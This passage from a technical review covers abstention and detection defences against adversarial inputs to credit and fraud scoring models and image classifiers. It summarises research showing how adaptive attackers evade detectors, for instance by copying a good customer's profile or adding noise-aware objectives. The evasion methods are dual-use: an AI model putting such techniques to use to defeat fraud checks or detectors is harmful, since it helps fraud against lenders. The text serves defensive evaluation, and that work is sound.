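The honest applicant differs from A in one tree and from B in three, so the score is 1. The altered application differs from both A and B in four trees, so its score is 4. It differs from C in only two trees, but C does not count because C defaulted and the model now predicts repayment. The two applications could get these different scores even if they had the same predicted probability, and therefore the same ambiguity. However, a thief who submitted an exact copy of A's record would reach the same five leaves as A and score 0.

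The method relies on training data covering very few of the possible configurations. Devos and colleagues counted the possible configurations for models trained on a California housing data set with eight features and about 20,600 records. Six trees allowed 62,248 configurations, and eight trees allowed 385,214. They expected attackers to reach combinations of leaves that no ordinary record reaches. To check this, they compared attacks with random changes of the same size to the same number of features. The attacks moved inputs to new leaves in many more trees, although the difference was smaller when the data had few features.

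In 2023 the researchers also proved that inputs with unusual configurations have a higher expected score than other inputs, assuming that no two tests in the ensemble are identical. The proof supports using the score as an alarm only if attackers do produce unusual configurations, so the experiments mostly have to establish that they do.

### Three sizes of attack

The 2022 experiments used eight data sets, none of them about credit or fraud. They cover speech sounds, spam email, spam web pages, forest types, particle physics, an older machine learning competition, and pairs of similar images. Devos and colleagues trained three kinds of ensemble on each data set: boosted trees built with XGBoost, ordinary random forests, and GROOT, a kind of random forest designed to resist small changes to its inputs.

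The experiments used models trained on four fifths of the data. For each model, 500 inputs that it classified correctly were chosen from the remaining fifth and altered in three ways. The size of an attack is the largest change to any feature, as a share of that feature's range.

- The smallest attack makes the least change that flips the prediction, and the search guarantees that no smaller change would do so.
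- The medium attack may change each feature by up to twice the median size of the smallest attacks.
- The largest attack may change each feature by up to five times that median.

The experiments usually mixed each set of 500 adversarial inputs with 2,500 clean ones. Those on the two smallest data sets used 1,080 and 920 clean inputs.

The actual budgets varied widely. For XGBoost, the median smallest attack changed features by at most 0.2% of their range on the spam email data and 3.2% on phoneme, the data set of speech sounds. The largest attacks could therefore change a feature by about 1% of its range on the spam data and 16% on phoneme. GROOT models were harder to fool but often less accurate. On the forest data, the median smallest attack grew from 1.4% of the range for XGBoost to 50% for GROOT, while accuracy on clean inputs fell from 89% to 69%.

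Unlike a loan applicant, these attackers could change every feature, and they had full access to the model.

### When attacks look safer than clean inputs

Ambiguity detected the smallest attacks well on every data set and with every kind of ensemble, because these attacks stop just across the decision boundary. With a larger budget, the attacker can push the input farther into the wrong class, and detection got worse in most cases.

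The ranking reversed on the phoneme data. Ambiguity is twice the probability of the class the model did not predict, so each mean ambiguity corresponds to a mean confidence in the predicted class.

| Phoneme inputs | Mean ambiguity | Mean confidence in the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.017 | 99.2% |
| Smallest attacks | 0.68 | 66% |
| Largest attacks | 0.008 | 99.6% |

The model was more confident about its mistakes on the largest attacks than about its decisions on clean inputs. AUROC fell below 0.5, so ambiguity was worse than random guessing at detecting these attacks. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the model would abstain on the more ambiguous clean inputs before it abstained on a typical large attack. Reversing the rule, so that the model abstains when it is unusually confident, would let the smallest attacks through and withhold decisions on the least ambiguous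 clean inputs.

The ensembles were also overconfident on clean data. None of the three classified more than 88% of phoneme inputs correctly, yet mean confidence was above 99%. A lender can check for overconfidence by comparing predicted probabilities with actual outcomes, without simulating an attack.

In their 2023 experiments, Devos and colleagues separated the size of an attack from the confidence it produces. They replaced the phoneme and spam email data with California housing and electricity data, used four attack methods to make 500 adversarial inputs each, and mixed these with 2,000 clean inputs. Two methods search for the closest input that the model gets wrong, and the model usually has low confidence in its answer to that input. A third searches within a fixed budget for the input that makes the model most confident in the wrong answer. The fourth uses only the model's predictions.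 It makes random changes, keeps those that move the prediction toward the wrong answer, and also tends to end with a confident mistake.

The table gives the AUROC of four scores, averaged over the eight data sets.

| Abstention score | XGBoost, unsure | XGBoost, confident | Random forest, unsure | Random forest, confident | GROOT, unsure | GROOT, confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
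| Output configuration | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Isolation forest | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Ambiguity is the best score for detecting attacks that lead to uncertain predictions, but it is much weaker against attacks that lead to confident ones. Averaging over all four attack methods hides this difference. For XGBoost, ambiguity's overall AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96 across data sets, but these values depend on how many attacks of each kind the researchers included. Fraudsters don't have to stop at the decision boundary, so the results for attacks that lead to confident predictions are the safer guide for a bank.

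A fifth score, ML-LOO, comes from research on neural networks. It sets each feature to zero in turn and measures how unevenly the predicted probability changes. On one data set, with GROOT models, its AUROC was 0.04, meaning it almost always ranked clean inputs as more suspicious than attacks. On pairs of handwritten digits, its AUROC was 0.86 to 0.93, depending on the ensemble. A lender therefore can't assume that a score that works on images will work on its own records.

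### How well output configurations work

Unlike ambiguity, the output-configuration score stayed reliable when the model was confidently wrong. On XGBoost models, its AUROC across the four attack methods was between 0.90 and 1.00 on every data set. Its lowest AUROC for any ensemble was 0.85, for GROOT on the forest data. An attacker can change the outputs of enough trees to make the model confident in the wrong label, but the resulting combination of leaves is still rare among training cases with that label.

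The score has no settings fitted to a particular attack, so none of the attacks in these experiments were used to tune it. It also runs quickly, usually taking less than 0.2 milliseconds per input in 2023. Comparing inputs with only 10% of the training cases hardly affected detection, and on the forest data it cut computing time by 97%.

Choosing a threshold is harder, as Devos and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their 2023 tests, they flagged every input that scored above the median. That made sense because half the test inputs were adversarial, but a bank that did the same would flag half its customers. Suppose the bank instead accepts a 5% false alarm rate, one application in a thousand is an attack, and the score catches 90% of attacks. The bank would still get about 55 false alarms for every attack it caught. AUROC does not reflect this problem, because it does not depend on how common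 attacks are.

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani had mixed results in *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024). They used four data sets of computer network and vehicle traffic, with models that label traffic as hostile or harmless. Half of the test inputs were adversarial. They measured whether each defended system gave the right final label, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Devos and colleagues.

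The output-configuration score, used as the defence, had an area under the curve of 0.99 and 1.00 on two data sets, but 0.50 and 0.38 on the other two. On the data set with an area of 0.50, the system labelled two thirds of harmless traffic as hostile, even though Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani had tuned the threshold for each data set. Neither the type of model nor the size of the attack explains the difference. XGBoost and random forests each had one success and one failure, and the score worked against changes of up to 0.015% of a feature's range on one data set but failed against changes of up to 0.01% on another.

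Their own detector, Iceman, reached at least 0.98 on all four. Before deployment, a verification program maps the regions where a permitted change would flip the model's prediction. Iceman then flags inputs that fall in or near those regions. The mapping took 33 to 155 minutes per data set, and the defender must choose a perturbation budget in advance. The same program also generated some of the test attacks, which may have favoured Iceman. The attackers knew the type of model and which features it used, but they did not try to avoid Iceman.

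### Alarms for unusual inputs

The two remaining scores in the table come from general-purpose anomaly detectors, which support novelty rejection. An isolation forest splits the data at random values of random features and counts the splits needed to separate an input from the rest, with unusual inputs needing fewer. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the data are around an input with how crowded they are around its neighbours.

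Neither anomaly detector did well against most attacks. In the 2023 experiments, the isolation forest's AUROC on XGBoost models did not exceed 0.62 on any data set. An ordinary record usually still looks ordinary after a small change, even if the change alters its path through many trees. The anomaly detectors did better when attackers had to make larger changes, as with GROOT, and against the largest attacks on the phoneme data, where ambiguity failed. Using ambiguity and an anomaly detector together could therefore detect both small and large attacks, but might miss medium ones. On phoneme, medium attacks already pushed ambiguity's AUROC below 0.5.

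Another approach is to train several boosted models and measure how much their predictions differ. *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko, 2020) uses ten models that differ only in the random choices made during training. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for two classes ranges from 0 bits when a model gives one class a probability of 1 to 1 bit when it gives each class a probability of one half. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction. Knowledge uncertainty is total uncertainty minus the average entropy of the individual models' predictions.

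| Fraud probabilities from ten models | Total uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| All say 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Five say 0.01, five say 0.99 | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |
| All say 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 0 |

In the first row, all the models make uncertain predictions about the payment. In the second, their predictions are confident but conflict, which suggests that the training data contained few similar payments.

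Malinin and colleagues tested whether knowledge uncertainty and total uncertainty could identify records from an unrelated source, using eight classification data sets that included census records and customer data. Knowledge uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.99, compared with 0.47 to 0.86 for total uncertainty. Total uncertainty was better at predicting the model's errors on ordinary data in all eight data sets. They also tried a method that needs less computation because it treats partly built versions of a single model as the ensemble, and its AUROC for unrelated records ranged from 0.67 to 0.93.

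The experiments did not test adversarial inputs. The unrelated records came from data on songs or medical scans, with values rescaled to fit the original features and categories filled in at random. A fraudster's altered application is usually much closer to the training data. If the change leads all ten models to the same wrong prediction, as in the last row of the table, knowledge uncertainty is zero. This could easily happen, since the models learn from the same data by the same method.

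### Fields that do not fit together

Tabular records often contain fields that depend on each other. An applicant who doubles their stated income but leaves the debt-to-income ratio unchanged has created a record that no honest applicant could have. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether anomaly detectors can find such inconsistencies.

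They train a separate detector for each class and compare an input only with clean records from its predicted class. An altered application from a likely defaulter may look normal among all applications, or among defaulters, but unusual among people who repay. The output-configuration score likewise compares an input only with training cases that have its predicted label.

The data came from Twitter users, intensive care patients and video transmissions, and the four target models were all tree ensembles. The boundary and HopSkipJump attacks query the target repeatedly, starting with a large change that flips the prediction and then moving back towards the original record. The other attacks are transfer attacks, which fool a substitute neural network and then submit the result to the target once. Itzhakev and colleagues counted only successful attacks and kept the false alarm rate below 5%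 for every class. The table shows the share of attacks that an isolation forest caught.

| Attack | Twitter users | Intensive care | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 100% | 95–97% | 25% at most |
| HopSkipJump | About 50% on two models, less on two | 20–30% | Slightly less than boundary |
| Transfer, random fields | 14–29% | 50–65% | Near 0% |
| Transfer, important fields | 0–20% | Below 30% | Near 0% |

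False alarm rates on the video data were between 0.07% and 1.45%, much lower than for some classes in the other two data sets, which may partly explain the low detection rates on the video data. The experiments also included an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce clean records and flags any record it reproduces badly. It usually caught fewer attacks than the isolation forest.

The isolation forest did better here than in the tree experiments, where the attacks were different. It mostly catches crude attacks that change many features. On the Twitter data, the query attacks changed about 103 of the 115 features, while the transfer attacks changed about 7. Similarly, Devos and colleagues found that the local outlier factor did reasonably well on several data sets against the crude attack that makes random changes.

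The attacks that were hardest to detect also needed the fewest queries. HopSkipJump typically made more than 100,000 queries per record, which a bank would notice, while a transfer attack made one. But transfer attacks fail more often. When they targeted important fields, they fooled the real model on 20% to 86% of Twitter records and 16% to 49% of intensive care records. The attacker also needs data to train a substitute model. Itzhakev and colleagues supplied as much data as the target model was trained on, but few fraudsters could get that many labelled loan files.

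The researchers also used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into a contribution from each field, to look for inconsistencies in how the model reached its decision. They flagged a record if any contribution fell outside the range seen in clean training records of the predicted class. The results were too erratic to rely on. The test caught every successful boundary attack on one Twitter model but only 0.1% of those on one intensive care model.

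These detectors learn only from clean records, so none had been fitted to the attacks. To look normal, the attackers kept values within valid ranges and, on the intensive care data, used regression models to update four fields that depended on others. But they did not know about the detectors or try to evade them.

### Surrogate models

Some detectors for tabular records approximate the scoring model with a simpler model, called a surrogate, and look for signs of attack in the surrogate. *Towards automated detection of adversarial attacks on tabular data* (Biczyk and Wawrowski, 2023) builds its surrogate from small sets of fields that are almost enough to determine the scoring model's decision. For example, if applicants with the same income and credit score always get the same answer whatever their age, income and credit score form one set. Two records are neighbours if they match on every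 field in one of these sets.

Each record then gets several diagnostic measures, including the number of its neighbours, the surrogate's uncertainty, and how often the neighbours' true outcomes match the model's prediction for the record. Biczyk and Wawrowski attacked three types of model on 22 data sets and tested whether the measures changed. They used HopSkipJump, PermuteAttack (which tries combinations of plausible field values), and ZOO (which estimates from the model's outputs how each feature affects the prediction).

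One statistical test compared the overall distributions before and after an attack and found a significant change in 88% of cases for HopSkipJump, 79% for PermuteAttack and 81% for ZOO. A second test compared each altered record with its original, which a bank would not have, and found a significant change in about 95% of cases for each attack. These percentages are not detection rates for individual records. Biczyk and Wawrowski did not fit a detector to any attack, so the study could not show how well one would detect unfamiliar attacks. None of the attackers tried to keep the measures stable.

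In *Adversarial Attacks Detection Method for Tabular Data*, Wawrowski, Biczyk and colleagues (2025) used the measures to train a detector. They used the same number of data sets, none about credit or card fraud, with four types of model and seven attacks, one of which was random noise. For each combination, they summarized the measures over the whole data set and trained a second classifier to decide whether an attack had taken place.

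They left one attack out of training at a time to test the detector on attacks it had not been fitted to. With XGBoost as the detector, balanced accuracy was 0.97. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of attacked and clean cases that the detector gets right. However, precision, the share of alarms that were real attacks, was exactly 1.00 for every attack left out. This suggests that the test sets contained only attacked data. If so, the result shows that the detector recognized new attacks but does not measure false alarms. When they left out one data set at a time instead, balanced accuracy was 0.96.

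The detector judges a whole batch of records, and the attacks in the experiments were extensive enough to lower the scoring model's balanced accuracy by about 0.7 in the median case. A lender would notice a drop that large without a detector once it knew the outcomes. If an attacker altered only one application in a thousand, the batch averages would barely change. The detector's most useful input was the scoring model's balanced accuracy, which requires true outcomes that a lender learns months later. Detectors without this input still had a balanced accuracy of 0.86 to 0.97, but several of their remaining inputs also require true outcomes.

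Wawrowski and colleagues also extracted a simple rule that doesn't need the record's true outcome. It signals an attack when uncertainty is below 0.23 and fewer than 35% of the neighbours' outcomes match the model's prediction. Comparing the record with similar past cases exposes confident mistakes that ambiguity misses. The researchers did not test adaptive attackers, and they warn that someone who knew the measures might alter a record while keeping it consistent with its neighbours.

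*Detecting Potential Local Adversarial Examples for Human-Interpretable Defense* (Renard, Laugel and colleagues, 2018) is the only one of these studies to use credit data. Unlike the others, it treats every application as possibly altered and identifies the fields that a person should verify. The method has four steps.

1. Generate many applications that get the opposite decision from the one under review.
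2. On the line between each of these and the application under review, find the point where the model's decision changes.
3. Train a small decision tree to imitate the model around those points.
4. Rank the fields by their importance in that tree.

Renard and colleagues ran their experiment on the German Credit data, with a random forest as the scoring model. In their one worked example, an applicant aged 47 got a loan by claiming to be 46. Age ranked third in importance (0.10), after the amount of credit (0.43) and credit history (0.28). They argue that age was the highest-ranked field that a customer could easily falsify.

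The study reports no detection rate and leaves tests with evasion attacks to later work, so it provides no evidence about unfamiliar or adaptive attackers. The method also does not determine which applications the lender should check. Asking for proof of age here would catch the lie, but the lender would also have to ask every honest applicant whose result depends on age.

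## Detection experiments with attackers who know the rejection rule

A fixed attacker only has to push an input across the decision boundary, but if the model abstains just beyond the boundary, an adaptive attacker has to push the input past that region too. Researchers have tested detectors against adaptive attackers, mainly on images, and have broken most of them.

### The extra distance an attacker must cover

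Suppose a lender uses logistic regression to estimate the probability of default. It approves applicants below 0.2, declines those above 0.8 and refers the rest to a reviewer. An applicant with an estimated default probability of 0.85 alters the application to get a loan.

Logistic regression adds up each field's contribution to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so the shift in log-odds measures how much the applicant has to change. The log-odds are 1.73 at a probability of 0.85, 0 at 0.5 and −1.39 at 0.2. A fixed attacker treats 0.5 as the cutoff and stops just past it, after a shift of 1.73, where the model abstains. An adaptive attacker continues to just below 0.2, a shift of 3.12, and gets automatic approval. If every extra 10,000 of stated income lowers the log-odds by 0.5, the fixed attacker overstates income by about 35,000 and the adaptive attacker by about 62,000. The rejection rule requires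 a change about 1.8 times as large but does not prevent the attack.

The rule stops applicants who can shift their log-odds by more than 1.73 but less than 3.12. Many real applicants may fall in this range, because they can edit only some of the fields. A lender could check this by taking past defaulters, giving their editable fields the most favourable plausible values, and counting how many then score between 0.2 and 0.5.

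The extra distance is 1.39 for every applicant who starts above 0.8, so it adds proportionally less to the shift that the riskiest ones need. An applicant who starts at 0.99 needs a shift of 5.98 instead of 4.60, or 1.3 times as much. The increase is also small in the earlier payment example, where adding reviewers lowers the approval cutoff from a fraud probability of about 0.038 to 0.01. A thief whose payment starts at 0.9 then needs a shift of 6.79 instead of 5.42, or 1.25 times as much.

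Boosted trees use the same scale. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) explains that they add up the values of the leaves an input reaches and convert the total into a probability. But a tree's contribution jumps when a field crosses one of its split points. A small lie could take an application from 0.85 to below 0.2, while a much larger lie about another field might change nothing. The factor of 1.8 therefore describes how far the score shifts rather than how large the lie is.

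With ambiguity rejection, the attacker only has to lower the default probability to both fool the model and avoid rejection. With novelty rejection, the altered application must also resemble the training data. Researchers often combine both conditions into one objective, such as the classifier's loss plus a weight λ times the abstention score, and search within the perturbation budget for the input that minimizes it.

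### Ten broken detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors of adversarial images, taken from seven papers, against three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one with full knowledge of it, and one who knew its type but had to train a substitute.

Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their designers had reported, even when the attacker did not know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector, which examined the classifier's internal layers, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false alarm rate of 28%.

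Attackers with full knowledge of the detectors evaded all ten. To show how much more they had to change each image, the table gives the average change, measured as Euclidean distance, for four detectors on MNIST digits.

| Basis of the abstention score | Average change needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 2.05 | |
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate detection network | 2.31 | 13% |
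| Disagreement between randomized versions of the classifier | 3.68 | 80% |
| Density of similar training images | 3.81 | 86% |

The two largest increases are close to the factor of 1.8 in the logistic example, and changes of that size start to be visible in the digits. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the density score failed even against attackers who did not know about it, since 80% of the altered images scored as more typical than the originals. Evading the disagreement score took changes about five times as large as usual, but people still could not see them.

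These two scores resemble methods for tabular data. The density score compares an input with training images of the predicted class, much as the output-configuration score compares lists of leaves. The disagreement score works like knowledge uncertainty across ten boosted models. In a first adaptive attack on the disagreement score, the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner, who ran the attack, then searched for images that many randomized versions of the classifier would misclassify in the same way, and the success rate rose to 98%.

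Another detector worked on MNIST because standard attacks slightly changed the border pixels, which are almost always zero in clean digits. An attacker who knows this can leave those pixels unchanged. An applicant who changes other figures but forgets to update the debt-to-income ratio can correct that mistake just as easily.

Keeping the detector secret gave little protection. An attacker who built their own version of the density score from a separate 5% of the training data evaded the real one with changes no larger than before. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (July 2026) reports a similar result for a score based on distance from the training data. Its attacks make large changes to an image without changing the label the classifier assigns. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught all of these images when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker included the distance in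 the objective, neither this detector nor a second one fitted to different data caught any.

### Deep neural rejection

In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues designed both a rejection rule and an attack on it. Their method trains separate classifiers on image representations from three layers of a neural network, then combines the results into one score per class. The score for a class falls as the image moves away from that class's training examples. The model abstains if no score exceeds a threshold, so this is a form of novelty rejection.

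The adaptive attacker looks for an altered image x′, within the perturbation budget, that minimizes

Ω(x′) = s_y(x′) − max s_j(x′),

where s_y is the score of the true class and the maximum covers every other class except rejection. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a photograph of a cat scores 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", so that Ω is 0.5. An attack that changes the scores to 0.1 and 0.3 lowers Ω to −0.2 and puts "dog" in front, but the model abstains because neither score exceeds 0.5. Raising the "dog" score further keeps lowering Ω, so the search continues and may take it past the threshold. A search for the smallest change that puts "dog" ahead would have stopped too early.

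Sotgiu and colleagues tested their model on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the threshold set so that it rejected 10% of clean images. As the limit on the attacker's changes rose from zero, the model at first rejected more of the altered images. At higher limits, the altered images became indistinguishable from training images and the defence failed. The model still did better than a network without a rejection rule, and slightly better than an earlier method that used only the last layer.

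*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) showed that these results were too favourable. Pintor and colleagues, who included four of the researchers behind the original defence, repeated the evaluation on 100 images. The original attack left the model with 75% accuracy, while a corrected attack reduced it to 3%. The 2019 attacker knew the rejection rule and had a sensible objective, but the search stopped before it converged for any of the images and sometimes got stuck in the region where the model abstains. For the corrected attack, they ran the search for longer and adjusted the objective to keep it out of that region.

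### Testing a detector properly

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tested an adaptive attack on it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and found stronger attacks on every one.

One of the thirteen defenses was a detector that adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores change too much. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. It can detect ordinary attacks because they either stop so close to the decision boundary that noise flips the prediction or make the classifier abnormally confident. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image from another class and searched for an altered image with nearly the same class scores. The detector caught 17% of these altered images when the search ignored the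 noise. When the search accounted for the noise, the detector caught none and the classifier was wrong every time.

This attack resembles copying a good customer's profile, but it copies the model's output instead of the record. Any abstention score that depends only on the output will treat the two inputs alike. A noise test would add little for a logistic scoring model because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, confidence and resistance to noise both depend on the distance from the boundary in logistic regression. An application that scores well below 0.2 would pass both the confidence test and the noise test.

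Two versions of another defence, trained on attacked images, were more robust. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the new attacks lowered the accuracy of one version from 30% to 11% and of the other from 55% to 37%. Tramèr and colleagues thought a better attack was unlikely to reduce these figures much further. The original test had used part of its perturbation budget to raise the scores of several wrong classes, although the attacker needed to raise only one.

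In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) describe a problem they call "perturbation waste", which is a particular risk when researchers add the classifier's loss and the abstention score together. In lending, for example, the search might make an application look ordinary while the model still declines it. Changing λ, the relative weight of the two terms, can help, but the right weight differs between inputs and may change during a single search.

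Their attack pursues one goal at a time. While the classifier is right, each step is meant to fool it, and once the classifier is wrong, each step is meant to lower the abstention score. A refined version also removes the part of each step that would undo progress on the other goal. They tested the attack on four detectors that nobody had broken. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the classifier and escaped detection at a false alarm rate of 5%, when each pixel could change by up to about 2.5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

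| What the detector examines | Success in the original tests | Success of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of weaknesses planted to lure attackers | 2% | 100% |
| Activity in the classifier's internal layers | At most 13% | 83% |
| Disagreement with a second classifier that sees a transformed image | At most 9% | 93% |
| Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% |

With the more usual budget of 8 steps, the attack succeeded every time on all four. At that budget, it still succeeded 62% to 98% of the time even if the defender flagged half of all clean images.

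These failures suggest several checks for a bank that simulates attacks on its own rejection rule. One is to remove the perturbation budget. As Pintor and colleagues note, an attacker without limits can always succeed by replacing the input with one from another class. In lending, the attacker could submit a good customer's whole record. If the simulated attacker still fails, the simulation is faulty. When Pintor and colleagues ran two strong standard attacks on six published image models, the attacks failed this check on some inputs for every model, so those models may be less robust than they seem.

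The bank should also check whether its attack software discards successful attacks. Pintor and colleagues found that versions of a common attack in four widely used libraries return the last input they try, even if an earlier one worked. An adaptive attacker should also do clearly better than a fixed one, and Tramèr and colleagues treat similar results as a warning sign that the adaptive attack does not suit the defence.

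A simulation can pass these checks and still miss a better attack. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand for the specific defence. Tramèr's later theorem on detection and classification provides a separate check on whether a result is plausible.

Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers report at least the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%. That 1% is lower than the 5% usual for account opening, but several times the 0.15% limit in the earlier online purchase example.

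### Detection papers from 2026

Two papers from November 2026 report very different detection rates for image classifiers, probably mainly because they tested different kinds of attackers. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) adds a detector to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the main test, the detector caught 99.97% of successful attacks and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 clean images. At that rate, a million payments would produce 270 false alarms, few enough for most banks. The attackers in this test had full access to the classifier, but they were fixed.

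In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) optimized a separate attack against each detector's abstention score. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, and the false alarm rate was about 5%. Of the attacks that fooled the classifier, the table shows the share that each detector accepted, for three sets of images.

| Abstention score | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
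|---|---|---|---|
| Low top-class probability | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy, computed from all class scores | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Distance from the training data | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Second network trained on adaptive attacks | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |

The first score is a form of ambiguity rejection. Its AUROC was between 0.02 and 0.09, so the altered images almost always looked safer than the clean ones. The largest attacks on the phoneme data produced a weaker version of this reversal, but here the attackers were aiming for it. The second network did better, though it accepted about 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN when the attacker's budget instead limited the total change to the image.

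Adaptive tests have become common in other recent work. In *GraphRectify* (2026), an October paper on moving a detector from one neural network to another, Vashagh and Razavi-Far use attacks that target both the classifier and the detector in the final evaluation. *USAD* (2026) tests a detector that compares a batch of images with clean data. Its attacker has full access to the classifier and the detector, and maximizes the classifier's loss minus the detector's test statistic. The two terms have equal weight, so the search could waste part of its budget in the way Bryniarski and colleagues describe.

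Some defences have withstood the adaptive attacks in their own papers. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) studies models that predict future video frames before choosing an action. When the attacker also tried to evade the detector, the measured damage to the predictions fell from 0.279 to 0.064. The paper argues that an attacker cannot both badly corrupt the predictions and evade the detector, because badly corrupted predictions no longer look like the model's usual output. A fraudster who fools a scoring model by copying a good customer's profile doesn't face this conflict.

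*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) presents a detector that searches the query history for attackers who send many slightly different queries. An adaptive attack evaded the detector only by adding a lot of noise to the images, which the paper considers self-defeating. Large changes are less of an obstacle in a loan file that nobody reads than in a photograph, which heavy noise would ruin.

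### Tree ensembles

None of the tree-ensemble experiments in the previous section included an adaptive attacker, so the output-configuration score was not tested against attempts to reach ordinary combinations of leaves.

Most attacks on image detectors follow gradients, so they do not carry over directly to tree ensembles, but researchers have long had other ways to attack these models. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) express finding the smallest change that flips a prediction as an optimization problem with yes-or-no variables and linear constraints, which a standard solver can solve. On handwritten digits, they found both boosted trees and random forests extremely easy to fool.

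That search targets only the classifier, but a researcher could add constraints to make it evade the rejection rule too. For ambiguity rejection, the researcher would require a default probability below 0.2 instead of 0.5. For the output-configuration score, the researcher could limit how many leaves may differ from those of a chosen training case, then repeat the search for other cases. This might be slow with a large ensemble, but it would be a much harder test of the score than the existing experiments.

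The two conditions may not conflict much. In the earlier example with five trees, the altered application had a score of 4. To lower it to 1, the applicant would have to reach at least four of the five leaves that borrower A or borrower B reached. Those leaves together predict repayment, so matching most of them would usually fool the model too. The difficulty is finding a valid application that reaches them when the applicant can edit only a few fields. Much of the strength of a detector for credit data may therefore come from the fields that applicants can't change, and image experiments don't measure this effect.

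### Forcing the model to abstain

An attacker may also want the model to abstain. The table compares the earlier lender, which abstains on scores between 0.2 and 0.8, with one that has no rejection rule and a single cutoff at 0.5.

| Starting default probability | Aim | Log-odds shift without the rule | Log-odds shift with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Get automatic approval | 1.73 | 3.12 |
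| 0.85 | Avoid automatic refusal | 1.73 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | Block a good applicant's automatic approval | 2.94 | 1.56 |

The rejection rule makes automatic approval harder to get, but it makes two other aims easier to achieve. An applicant who expects to persuade a human reviewer can avoid refusal with only a fifth of the shift needed without the rule. Someone who wants to block a good applicant's approval needs about half the shift they would need without it.

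In the earlier example with two normal classes, a model that abstains between −0.5 and 0.5 decides 69.1% of clean inputs correctly. An attacker who can move any input by up to 1 could push more than half of these into the band, leaving 30.9% of all inputs correctly decided. Without the band, the same attacker would reduce correct decisions from 84.1% to 50%. The band replaces many wrong decisions with abstentions, but fewer clean inputs get a decision.

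The image experiments give some indirect evidence that small changes can make a model abstain. In the tests by Sotgiu and colleagues, when the attacker could make only small changes, the rejection rate rose with the size of change allowed, even though the attacker was trying to avoid rejection. The researchers score an abstention as an error on a clean image but as correct on the same image after the slightest change. This makes sense when the attacker wants a wrong decision, but it hides the harm when the attacker wants the model to abstain.

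Outsiders can seldom edit someone else's loan application, although a dishonest broker or data supplier might. Outsiders can more easily submit borderline applications of their own, which take up reviewers' limited time. They could also weaken the rejection rule if the lender keeps resetting its threshold to meet a coverage target. Suppose the lender refers the least certain 10% of 10,000 applications, or 1,000 cases, to reviewers, and a fraud ring adds 500 that the model scores as more uncertain than any of these. The lender now refers 1,050 of 10,500 applications, but these include only 550 of the original 1,000, and the other 450 get an automatic decision. The lender can prevent this by setting the threshold on older cases that it has already verified, but it would then have to review all 1,500.

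## Models trained to abstain under attack

Many of the detectors that adaptive attackers have broken were added to a classifier that was already trained. Other researchers train the classifier and the rejection rule together to withstand attacks, or at least make the classifier robust before adding the rule. Their evidence comes from images, apart from one small test on other kinds of data.

### Why a rule needs a robust classifier

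One simple rule is to abstain on any input within a distance γ of the decision boundary. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, calculate what this rule costs and what it prevents. They give each clean input a margin, which is its distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the model gets the input wrong. F(m) is the share of clean inputs with a margin below m. If an attacker can move an input by up to ε, then:

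- the model abstains on or misclassifies a share F(γ) of clean inputs
- the attacker can get a wrong decision accepted for at most a share F(ε − γ) of inputs.

An attacker has to push the margin below −γ to get a wrong decision accepted. An attack lowers the margin by at most ε, so it can succeed only on inputs whose original margin is below ε − γ.

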